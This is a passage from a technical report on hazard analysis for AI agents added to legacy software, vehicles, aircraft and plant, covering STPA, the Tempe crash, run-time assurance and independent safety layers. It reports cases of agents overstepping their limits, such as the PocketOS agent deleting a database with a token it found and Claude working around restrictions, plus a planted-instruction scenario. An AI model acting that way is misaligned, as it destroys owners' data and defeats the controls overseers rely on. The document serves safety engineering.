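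| Wrongly given | It orders the main pump out of service while the standby is already in pieces | The site has no working pump | The software refuses any order that would leave a site without a working pump |
| Wrong time or order | It sends the crew to open the pump before the electrician has disconnected it | The pump can start while somebody is working on it | The software holds back the order to open a pump until the electrician confirms the disconnection |
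| Wrong duration | It closes the order while the crew is still working, so operators see the pump as available | The pump can start while somebody is working on it | Only the crew leader can end an outage |

A crew that follows good practice also locks the power off itself, so a mistake in the timing or length of an outage would normally hurt someone only if the lock were also missing. The requirements add a second barrier and should not replace the lock. People or conventional software must meet all four requirements, because nobody can show that the agent always would.

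Causal scenarios test whether a requirement is good enough. There are several ways in which the agent could order the main pump out of service while the standby is unavailable:

- A crew dismantled the standby last week and never recorded it.
- The records are correct, but the agent confuses pump 2 with pump 12.
- Somebody has planted an instruction in a note that the agent reads.
- A supervisor takes the standby out of service by phone just after the agent has checked it.
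- The agent schedules the job for Thursday, when the standby will be back, and the dispatcher moves it to Tuesday to fill a gap.

The requirement in the table deals with the confused pump numbers and the planted instruction, because the software refuses the order whatever the agent's reason for writing it. It does not deal with the unrecorded repair, because the software would consult the same incorrect records. It may also miss the phone call and the rescheduled job, where the agent made no mistake but conditions changed after it wrote the order. A better requirement is to check again just before the crew starts and to have an operator confirm that the standby runs. The utility would probably not have found this requirement by asking only how the agent might fail.

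The amount of work depends on the agent's authority. If its account has six commands, the four questions produce 24 cases. If the utility lets the agent use a planner's full account with 60 commands, there are 240, some involving commands nobody expects it to use. For example, the software might have a command from 2006 that cancels all open orders at a site, which planners use when a site closes. An agent faced with 200 duplicate orders after a burst main could use that command to clear them and cancel an urgent repair as well. PocketOS's agent similarly used deletion to remove an obstacle quickly.

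STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and two competent teams can come up with different lists without either being able to prove that its own is complete. The lack of probabilities matters less for the agent than it would for a conventional part, because the utility has no trustworthy failure rate for the agent from which to calculate them.

### Comparison with the physical accidents

Some of the mechanisms match closely. On Swissair Flight 111, the cabin-bus switch did not cut off the entertainment network, and at Railway the 48-hour delay did not cover deletions made through the API. Both safeguards worked only on the route their designers had in mind. The labels were also misleading in similar ways. The network was considered "non-essential" and the token was for managing domains, but neither description covered what the network or token could do to the rest of the system.

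An API that deletes data without requiring confirmation is reasonably safe as long as its callers know what they are deleting, just as the Nimrod's relief valve was safe as long as the aircraft was on the ground. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the assumptions behind Railway's API hold less well for agents.

The comparison is weaker on reversibility, because Railway could restore the data, whereas the deaths on the Nimrod and Flight 111 could not be undone. But the recovery did not help the rental firms that had to serve customers without booking records on a Saturday morning, and some actions in software are hard to reverse. Five days after the Binance theft, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, or 45%, had been frozen or intercepted. A work order also becomes harder to cancel once a crew starts acting on it.

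Attackers make a larger difference because they can deliberately create a combination of events that an engineer might dismiss as too unlikely. The conditions behind the Fort Totten collision came together by chance, but Binance's attackers spent five months arranging the conditions they needed. STPA can include an attacker among the causal scenarios, as in the example of the planted note, but an estimate based on past accidents usually cannot account for one.

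Harm in business software can happen much faster than in an aircraft fire, or go unnoticed for far longer. The crew of Flight 111 had about 21 minutes between the first smell and the crash, while the PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds, too little time for a person to notice and step in. But the police in Philadelphia did not learn where the false tip had come from for almost three months, and a wrongly cancelled repair could stay hidden until the pump failed.

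### Whether these are ordinary access-control failures

Many people who responded to Crane's post blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with important work, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A more general objection is that these incidents are ordinary access control failures, which a careless employee or badly written script could also cause.

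There is good evidence that these hazards also exist without AI agents. The customer who lost data on 13 April used the same command as the PocketOS agent and mentioned no AI. The official entry for ServiceNow's flaw classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a weakness that any program can have. An overly broad permission helped Binance's attackers. Railway's new delay protects customers from their own mistakes as much as from an agent's.

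The incidents differ in how the mistake came about. The customer on 13 April meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. A simple script would probably have stopped with an error when the credentials didn't match, and would not have searched unrelated files for another way to get access. A careless employee might have done so, but most employees would have hesitated before using a password they had found by accident. Abdelwahab argues that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on. Railway benefits from stressing the agent's role, but Anthropic has less reason to exaggerate it, and its report also describes Claude working around restrictions.

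Access control also doesn't stop an agent from doing harm with a permission it is supposed to have. The Philadelphia tip form was open to the public, so the agent didn't have to bypass any control to submit a false tip. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, in which a series of individually permitted actions breaks a limit on the system as a whole. In its example, an agent that manages a mobile network moves capacity away from the emergency services in small steps. Each step passes its own check, but together they make the network miss a recovery time that the rules require. The paper doesn't measure how common this problem is, and two human planners could do something similar to the utility's pumps. But an agent has more opportunities to do so, because it may issue thousands of commands while a person reviews only a handful.

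Tighter permissions would have prevented or reduced several of these losses, so the objection is right about much of the remedy, and an owner should start there. But permissions that are safe for an employee may not be safe for an agent that takes over the work. The utility's planners may have had a command since 2006 that cancels every open order at a site, and never misused it, because they knew what it did and would have had to explain themselves afterwards. The software never had to prevent misuse, so the utility should not count those years as evidence that the command is safe for an agent.

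## Analyse the hazards of AI added to vehicles, aircraft and plant

Like business software, vehicles, aircraft and plant depend on people's knowledge, but they also have automatic safeguards for when people make mistakes. A company that adds a new controller may switch off some of these safeguards to make the controller work. Uber had done so in the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### The Tempe collision

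Uber's Advanced Technologies Group installed its own driving system in a production car, the Volvo XC90. The system used AI built only for driving, not a general-purpose model. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the final seconds before the impact from the car's recorded data.

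| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her as an unknown object, which the system expected to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
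| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |

The system detected the woman from about 350 feet away but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators occasionally encountered them and its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

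Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity, the system waited a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. It did not alert the operator when this second began, and the car covered about 60 feet during the delay. The system could then brake hard if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it only sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

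By a rough calculation, the car would have hit the woman at about 18 mph instead of 39 if it had braked at the full 0.71 g from the moment the system recognised the emergency. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the same calculation gives an impact speed still above 30 mph.

The Volvo had a factory-fitted system that warns of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake.

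Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. Its pedestrian braking could avoid or soften a collision only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the test car was travelling at about 44 mph. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, and found the car could avoid the dummy or at least slow down considerably.

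The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before impact, whereas an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators also contributed. The disabled braking system, which Volvo had designed for drivers who fail to react, was therefore one of several missing safeguards.

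### Displaced safeguards

Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking without replacing everything it did. Switching it off was defensible in itself, since two systems sending conflicting commands to the same brakes could also have been dangerous. But the NTSB criticised Uber's own emergency braking for being worse, in some respects, than Volvo's.

| Safeguard | Before the change | At the time of the crash |
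|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | Alert 2.5 seconds before impact, in Volvo's simulation | Alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Emergency braking | Starts 1.4 seconds before impact in the simulation, to avoid a collision or soften it | Brakes hard only if that would prevent the collision, after a one-second delay |
| Attention to the road | The driver has to watch in order to steer | The operator watches a system that seldom needs help |
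| Second operator | One person watches the road while another takes notes | One person does both, using a tablet |

An engineer can check any addition by making a similar table. For each safeguard in the affected area, the table lists what triggers it, how quickly it acts and how strongly, with the same details for whatever replaces it. Uber's system did have emergency braking, but these details show that it was a poor substitute.

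By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking could stay on. It also let its own system brake to soften an impact and gradually eliminated the one-second delay. A company that fits a self-driving kit to a truck with factory emergency braking has to resolve the same conflict between the two systems, preferably before the truck goes on the road.

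Adding AI can also lead people to rely less on a safeguard that is still connected. Suppose the invented utility's agent starts summarising alarms for the control room. Every alarm still appears on the old screen, but operators who find the summaries reliable will look at that screen less often. CISA and its partner agencies warn that people who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it. Testing the alarms would not reveal this problem, so the utility also has to ask who would still be watching the old screen.

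### AI that gives advice

The risk that the AI will displace a safeguard depends partly on how much control it has over the host system. It can advise people, change settings that a conventional controller then follows, or control the machine directly.

In industrial plant, predicting when equipment will need maintenance is an established kind of advice. In a fictional example from CISA and its partners, a plant wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. It requires that false alarms be rare and that data collection use no more than 80% of the network's capacity. Such predictions usually come from a model trained only for that purpose.

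The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how rare faults are. Suppose a model checks the utility's pumps every week, and 5 in 1,000 checks involve a faulty pump. If the model catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy pumps, 1,000 checks will produce about 5 true alarms and 50 false ones. Operators would soon start ignoring the alarms, even though the model is right 95% of the time.

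A general-purpose model can advise on a wide range of subjects. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, suggests that language models might summarise plant data in reply to operators' questions or draft safety documents. Carmakers have added language-model assistants to cars already on the road. In June 2023, Mercedes-Benz began a trial that offered ChatGPT to owners of more than 900,000 cars in the United States. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, so such an update needs no advance approval. An assistant that only talks can still do harm, for example by telling a driver that a brake warning can wait.

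### AI that changes settings

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) surveyed research on connecting language models to physical control systems. They favour using the model as a slow supervisor that chooses a target or a limit every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller does the fast work of keeping the machine stable.

At the invented utility, the agent could choose the target water level for a storage tank while the 1998 control system ran the pumps. If the agent answered slowly, its target would be based on old readings. If a call to the model failed, the controller would keep the previous target. Du and Chan treat a plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance, much as an engineer would treat a gust hitting an aircraft.

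This lets engineers calculate how much a wrong setting can affect the command to the machine. If the setting is wrong by *δ*, the command is wrong by at most *L* × *δ*, where *L* measures how strongly the controller reacts to a change in the setting. Suppose the utility's controller changes pump speed by at most 20 percentage points for each metre of change in the target level. A 10-centimetre error then alters the speed by at most 2 points, but a three-metre error could alter it by 60.

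The calculation is useful only if somebody knows how large the model's errors can be and how often large ones occur. Du and Chan assume a limit on the probability of large errors but don't derive one for any particular model. They call their result a design template rather than a theorem, and they consider the widespread lack of stability proofs to be the field's central open problem. The utility could reduce its dependence on this assumption by having a simpler mechanism reject any target outside a safe range.

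A language model can also write a controller's program without running it, which gives people time to check the program first. But the owner may not know that a model was involved. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain increasing amounts of code written by language models. CISA and its partners say that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. They advise owners to demand details from the supplier and the ability to switch AI features off. Otherwise, replacing an old part could add an AI system and a new outside connection to a plant.

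### AI in direct control

Two companies have fitted automation to the Cessna Caravan, a small aircraft often used for cargo. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Joby's converted aircraft flew 3,199 miles without control inputs from the safety pilot on board. On 21 October 2026, a Caravan with Reliable Robotics' system taxied, took off and landed at Albuquerque with nobody touching the controls, according to *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). A safety pilot was on board, and a second pilot supervised from more than 700 miles away. Neither account suggests that a general-purpose model flies the aircraft.

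The FAA has not yet certified Reliable's system. The company needs a supplemental type certificate for the modified Caravan, and Aviation Week's *FAA OKs Reliable Robotics’ Certification Basis For Autoflight* reports that the FAA has agreed to a certification basis under Part 23, its rules for smaller aeroplanes. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA* reports that the FAA has also accepted the company's plan for showing compliance. That plan lists the evidence the company has to produce, so accepting it does little to show that the system is safe. Nexithon Technologies reports that the company's schedule puts the first approval 18 to 24 months away, with a pilot still in the cockpit. Moving the pilot to the ground requires a separate approval and will take at least three years.

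In the meantime, Reliable is flying under a three-year federal programme. Daleo (2026) explains in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* that the programme collects data for the FAA's future certification standards and allows some commercial services, such as regional cargo flights, before certification. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Reliable's chief executive expects taking part to speed up his company's certification. The FAA will therefore learn what to require partly from companies that are waiting for its approval.

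Bloomberg (2026) reported in April that Reliable's fully uncrewed system had passed a military airworthiness review and that the company had a contract with the US Air Force. That result doesn't carry over to civil flights, which are a different use under different rules.

Reliable's schedule also shows how a company can replace a safeguard before removing it. A pilot in the cockpit looks out for other aircraft, which a pilot on the ground can't do in the same way. The company is developing a collision-avoidance radar to take over this task and hopes to have it approved by the end of 2027. Cook (2026), in *Autonomous flight startup Reliable Robotics opens Seattle area radar hub*, reports that the company is opening an engineering centre near Seattle. Whether the radar can fully replace the pilot's lookout will depend partly on how well it detects small aircraft with no transponder.

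Regulators have been willing to approve more automation for emergencies. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, have approved a system for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO that can choose an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land if the pilot is incapacitated. The system is standard equipment, not a retrofit. When it takes over, there is usually nobody else who can land the aircraft, so it displaces very little human control.

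Researchers have gone further with general-purpose AI on robots. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, so the model itself moves the robot's arm. Du and Chan found that greater capability often came with weaker formal safety assurance. They also note that language models are too slow for the innermost control loops, which can require a response in less than a millisecond.

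An older industrial robot typically repeats one programmed path behind a fence. If a model can choose a new path each time, the owner has to recheck whether the fence is far enough away, whether the arm can drop something over it, and whether the emergency stop acts soon enough. Whoever adds the model may also take on a manufacturer's legal duties under European machinery rules.

### What the guidance asks of an addition

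On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, much of which is old. The guidance explicitly covers language models and AI agents. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If owners still want AI, they should test it on separate equipment before connecting it to the live plant, and send data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent connection into the plant's network. They should also update their existing safety and emergency procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail.

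This advice is sensible for a retrofit, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum performance for an acceptable AI system. CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards are mostly aligned with office computing.

Aviation regulators are working on more exact requirements, though mainly for narrower kinds of AI. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), from the University of the Witwatersrand, summarises the work of EASA and the FAA. Conventional aircraft development pairs each design stage with a test, which engineers draw as a V. EASA adds a parallel branch for preparing data and for training and validating the model, which turns the V into a W. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in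 use and needs extra monitoring.

The Witwatersrand paper lists evidence such as records of how the developer trained the model, proof that the training data represent real operating conditions, and a definition of the conditions in which the AI may operate. A firm that trains a small network to recognise runways could produce all of this. A firm that adds a commercial language model to an aircraft probably could not, because it has no access to the training data and the developer did not choose the data for that aircraft.

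In research for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Their hypothetical aircraft has three cameras, and a neural network estimates from the images how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and which way it is pointing. The flight management system and autopilot then steer the aircraft after touchdown. The researchers assigned this function to the most demanding assurance level, and considered one version that a pilot can override and another with no human involved.

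Paul and colleagues argue for safety by trying to establish that the developers' intent is right and that the system carries it out correctly and has the innocuity Bloomfield and Rushby describe. They conclude that existing standards may be inadequate for AI and that their approach is promising but needs more work. Their arguments currently cover only neural networks trained on labelled examples, and the report isn't FAA policy. The runway network has an advantage over a general-purpose model because it produces two measurements that engineers can compare with the aircraft's true position.

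The nuclear work deals more directly with general-purpose AI. In September 2024 the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper on what to consider when developing AI for nuclear use. Adelard discusses language models by name and identifies their lack of a specification as a basic obstacle to analysing their hazards. It recommends studying the whole system, including the people in it, before studying the AI component. It also assumes that the AI stops learning before it enters service, because showing that every later change is safe would probably be infeasible. Like the American runway study, this is advice to a regulator, not approval of any installation.

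### Physical limits on what AI can do safely

An analyst who has worked only with business software may underestimate how much response time matters. When a valve in a water main closes suddenly, a pressure wave travels along the pipe at roughly a kilometre per second, so in a two-kilometre main it reaches the far end and returns in about four seconds. An agent that takes five seconds to answer can't react in time. It could choose a slower closing speed in advance, but something faster has to handle the surge. Running the model in a distant data centre adds further delay, which can vary with network traffic.

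Sensors may also fail in ways that the data doesn't show. A tank gauge from 1998 may stick in cold weather, and the operators may know to tap it or compare it with the pumps' running time. An agent that receives only the gauge reading has nothing to check it against. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear. The utility could give the agent some of this evidence too, but only if the old plant has sensors that measure it.

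Frequent small adjustments can wear out a machine even if each one is correct. Suppose a valve lasts for 100,000 movements. If operators adjust it ten times a day, it should last about 27 years. If the agent adjusts it once a minute to save a little electricity, it will reach that limit in 69 days. A week-long test would show the savings but probably not the wear.

The owner also has to decide what the machine should do if the AI stops. Software can often fail safely by refusing to act, since deleting data is usually worse than doing nothing, but physical processes continue even when the AI does nothing. A car can usually pull over and stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands.

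Suppose the utility lets the agent set pump speeds directly, and the agent stops responding at 1 a.m., while the pumps are filling a tank at 20 centimetres an hour and the water is 60 centimetres from overflowing. If the pumps keep their last setting, the tank overflows at 4 a.m. If they stop, the tank may run dry when demand rises in the morning, and a main that loses pressure can draw in dirty water through its leaks. The best choice is probably to return control to the level switches that ran the pumps before the utility added the agent, but this works only if the installer left them connected.

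## Limit what the AI can do to the old system

Once the utility knows how its agent could cause harm, it can try to prove that the agent won't, or it can arrange the combined system so that the agent's mistakes do no serious damage. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers pay too much attention to proving the AI safe and too little to using it safely.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

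Bloomfield and Rushby call the alignment of opaque AI models an intractable problem for engineers. Developers train a language model to suppress harmful outputs, but its defects are individually rare but extremely numerous, so some will always remain. Checks outside the model can be conventional programs simple enough to verify fully. In their example, an uncrewed aircraft flown by AI is safe as long as it stays inside an agreed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary without anyone having to know why the AI was heading there.

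Winther and Fredriksen also argue that an owner that has to prove its AI safe will choose a simpler AI or restrict the one it has, and so lose some of the benefit. Most owners want AI to make a system work better, and conventional equipment can continue to keep the system safe. A retrofit has an advantage here because the host system already has an approved controller.

Winther and Fredriksen prefer an arrangement in which the host also has an independent safety function, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A monitor watches the plant and switches control from the AI to the old controller if the plant starts to go wrong. If that fails too, the safety function still acts, so they regard the AI's errors as mainly a problem of reliability.

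This is a little too optimistic. A safety function can fail each time the plant needs it, so an AI that triggers it more often makes accidents more likely, even if the function hasn't changed. Suppose operators at the invented utility used to trigger an overflow trip once in ten years, and the trip fails one time in 100. The tank would overflow about once in 1,000 years. If the agent triggers the trip twice a year, the tank would overflow about once in 50 years. The monitor is supposed to prevent this, but the utility would have to show that it does.

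The best argument for working on the AI itself is that some harms have no simple check. A schedule for 40 repairs is hard to write, but a conventional program can easily confirm that no crew is in two places at once and no site loses both its pumps. Checking whether the agent has put the most urgent repairs first is about as hard as choosing the order, because the checker would have to read the same notes and weigh the same faults. A second model could try, but it might make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves accept that both approaches have merit.

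Sometimes an owner can change the task so that a simple check is enough. A driverless shuttle bus that shares the road needs AI to recognise pedestrians, and a conventional guard can't reliably check the AI's perception. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the bus its own isolated track. Similarly, the utility could limit its agent to choosing among five pumping plans that engineers have approved. The agent could still choose the wrong plan for the day, but it couldn't create a dangerous one.

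### Take away authority first

The strongest limits remove the AI's authority to act on the old system, while weaker ones let it act and are intended to catch harmful results. An owner should start with the strongest limit that still lets the AI do its job, and will usually need to combine it with others.

The strongest limit is to have no connection between the AI and the old system. Staff export data from the old system, give it to the AI and decide what to do with the answer. The old system needs little more than a way to export data. This limit fails when somebody copies a wrong answer into the controls by hand, or when a busy department sets up a connection to save time.

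Read-only access is more convenient, but an old host may not offer it. A control system from 1998 may have a single password for both reading and changing values. The utility can avoid this problem by copying the data to a separate database and connecting the agent only to the copy. A data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, strengthens the separation. Without such a copy, reading can itself change the old system. In some old software, for example, opening an alarm marks it as seen.

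If the agent has to write, the utility should permit only the commands it needs. Old software often can't divide permissions that finely. It may have a single planner role that allows all 60 planner commands, with no way to grant only the six the agent needs. In that case, the utility can put a small program, called a gateway, between the agent and the software. The gateway holds the planner's password, accepts those six commands and rejects all others. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the software. A gateway would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which used a token it found to command Railway directly.

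A gateway also can't detect when a permitted command is a bad idea. If one of the six commands closes a work order, the agent can close the wrong one.

### Make actions slow, small and reversible

Staging an action means the agent prepares it and something else has to release it. The agent might save a work order as a draft until a planner approves it, or the software might wait an hour before carrying out a deletion. The host needs somewhere to keep the draft, and undoing an action requires a record of what was there before. Software from 2006 may overwrite the old value, in which case the gateway can save a copy before each change in a place the agent can't reach.

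Even software that supports undo can't reverse some physical effects, such as water spilling from a tank. Restoring an earlier state can also do harm if conditions have changed, as Knight Capital found when it went back to its previous code. Waiting is dangerous when the action is urgent, so the utility would need a faster route for repairs after a burst main.

Range and rate limits suit pump settings better. A range limit rejects any target level outside, say, 2 to 4 metres. A rate limit allows the target to move by no more than 10 centimetres an hour. If the agent tries to raise the target by 60 centimetres, the change takes six hours, which gives an operator a fair chance of noticing it. Many old controllers accept any number because only trained engineers used to enter settings, so the utility may have to enforce both limits in the gateway.

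A value can be within the fixed range and still be wrong. A target of 3.8 metres may be fine on most days but dangerous while workers are repairing the overflow pipe, and a fixed range takes no account of the repair. Making the limit depend on the state of the plant would help, but the check would then need accurate information about that state and be harder to verify.

### Run-time assurance with a trusted fallback

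Run-time assurance deals with this by watching the plant as well as the command. A simple, trusted monitor lets the AI work until the plant approaches a limit, and then hands control to a fallback. In some old systems, the only protection is part of the ordinary controller. Winther and Fredriksen think a monitor can often work there too, provided the owner can support three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the system has left its set bounds, and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
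2. The old controller can keep the system safe once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

The second claim may get less scrutiny than it needs. The old controller earned its good record in ordinary operation, when it was in control the whole time. As a fallback, it has to take over from whatever state the AI has left the plant in, perhaps with every pump at full speed and the tank nearly full, so the owner has to test the controller from those states.

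The first claim depends on time. Suppose the water in the utility's tank can rise by 60 centimetres an hour, the monitor checks it every 5 minutes, and the fallback needs 10 minutes to stop the flow. The water could then rise 15 centimetres before the flow stops. If the gauge can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the monitor has to hand over to the fallback when the water is at least 20 centimetres below the overflow. That margin is easy to keep in a tank, but the same monitor and fallback would be far too slow for the pressure wave from a suddenly closed valve.

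A monitor can also limit how useful the AI is. If it checks each command against conventional rules, it will reject some unconventional commands that are better than the conventional ones. A monitor that checks only the state of the plant can allow unusual commands and intervene later, but only where the plant changes slowly enough to leave time for that.

### The X-62A test aircraft

The US Air Force has tested run-time assurance at much higher speeds on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that it rebuilt for research. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flights in September 2024 with a system called Guardrails. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft's motion, a set of safety limits, and a backup manoeuvre, which was a level 180-degree turn. During the flight, it predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that turn immediately. The smallest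 safety margin along the predicted path is *h*, and Guardrails uses it to mix two commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

The constant *β* sets how early Guardrails starts to intervene. When the margin is large, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control. At a *λ* of 0.25, the aircraft receives a mix of 75% the pilot's command and 25% the backup's. Control therefore shifts gradually, whereas a simpler monitor would switch all at once.

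Over five flights, Guardrails passed all 14 tests, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits on altitude, position or g-force. In one test, the pilot pulled for much more than the 4 g limit. Guardrails capped the command at 4 g, but the aircraft overshot by a fraction of a g because it responds with a slight delay. An owner should therefore set the software limit a little inside the real one. Guardrails' model of the aircraft left out wind and treated the aircraft as a single point. That was good enough for these flights, but an old pumping station may have no model of its behaviour at all.

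These tests used Guardrails to restrain a human pilot, so they are not direct evidence about AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related run-time assurance system applied to a neural network that had learned to fly by trial and error. After some tuning, the assurance system kept the aircraft within its limits, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

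*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents flying the real aircraft used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of other aircraft over eight flights. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that the Air Force also installed an outside developer's agent that month and tested improved safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. He does not state how often the rules were triggered or whether they ever failed.

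The aircraft is being upgraded with a new radar and more computing power. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the Air Force has received more than 30 proposals for test flights in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, although the organisers had planned to define only three. Pilots remain on board and are responsible for safety, so even this aircraft has a layer of protection beyond run-time assurance.

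A standard F-16 flown in Florida this summer is a closer match to an ordinary retrofit. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was controlling the aircraft through an add-on kit. The kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software, so some of the old evidence about that software still applies. The pilot can flip a switch to take back control, but this helps only if the pilot notices a problem in time.

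### A separate trip

A hard-wired trip is the simplest of these mechanisms and often the easiest to trust. In the utility's tank, it could be a float that rises with the water and cuts power to the pumps through a relay, with no software involved. The trip needs its own sensor and its own path to the motors, and stopping the motors must be safe. An old station may already have a float that looks like a hard-wired trip, but if it stops the pumps through the 1998 controller, it fails whenever the controller does.

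A trip can fail without anyone noticing until the water rises. Its float can jam, or an electrician can bypass it during a repair and forget to reconnect it. A trip also protects against only the danger its sensor measures. The float does not protect against an empty tank, and stopping the pumps may help to cause one. No relay can detect a work order that sends a crew to the wrong pump.

Shutdowns are disruptive, so nuclear plants usually try a milder correction first. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that keeps shutdowns rare by bringing the plant back if it strays from a safe range, and a shutdown system that stops the plant. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard of evidence.

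### Why independence decides the result

Suppose the utility protects its pumps with a range check, a human reviewer and a trip. The figures here are illustrative. The agent handles 50,000 tasks a year, each of which sets a pump, and 1 setting in 500 is unsafe, which makes 100 unsafe settings a year. The range check stops 90 of them. The reviewer stops 80% of the remaining 10, or only 20% if the reviewer tends to miss the same plausible-looking values as the range check.

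| | Reviewer's misses are unrelated to the check's | Reviewer misses the same plausible values |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe settings a year | 100 | 100 |
| Left after the range check | 10 | 10 |
| Left after the reviewer | 2 | 8 |
| Left after a trip that fails 1 time in 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average time between accidents | 50 years | about 12 years |

The pessimistic column is more realistic. The range check removes absurd settings, such as a target level higher than the tank, so the ten that reach the reviewer all look reasonable.

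An ordinary test of the reviewer might not reveal this. Suppose the utility shows the reviewer all 100 unsafe settings without running the range check first, and the reviewer catches 78 of the 90 absurd ones and 2 of the 10 plausible ones. The reviewer scores 80%, as hoped. But the range check would have caught the 78 anyway, so in service the reviewer stops only 2 in 10 of the unsafe settings that reach it. The utility has to measure each layer on the cases that earlier layers miss.

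The trip matters even more. Suppose a stuck gauge that shows a nearly full tank as half empty causes two of the eight settings that get past the reviewer. A float independent of the gauge would still stop the pumps 99 times in 100. If the trip uses the same gauge, it fails both times, and the utility has about two accidents a year instead of one every 12 years. Every layer could still have passed its own test with a working gauge.

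Owners can't fully prove that their layers are independent. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are unrelated, both would fail once in 100 million uses, but Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication simplistic. Some situations are hard for every system, and testing can't feasibly show that such situations are rare enough. The practical response is to choose layers that work in different ways. For example, a misleading note may deceive both the agent and the reviewer, but it won't affect a float that responds only to water.

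Another advantage of layers is that the utility can test them separately. One accident in 50 years is one in 2.5 million tasks. To be 95% confident of that rate from experience alone, the utility would need about 7.5 million tasks without an accident, which would take 150 years. Showing with the same confidence that a trip fails no more than once in 100 uses takes about 300 successful tests. This reduction in testing depends on how well the utility can defend the assumption that the layers fail independently.

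With the same figures, if a new version of the model makes a tenth as many unsafe settings, in the same mix of absurd and plausible ones, accidents also fall to a tenth. But if it stops making only the 90 absurd settings, which the range check already caught, the accident rate does not change, because the ten plausible ones still reach the reviewer and eight still reach the trip. So the utility can learn little from a supplier's claim of a tenfold improvement unless it knows which errors have gone.

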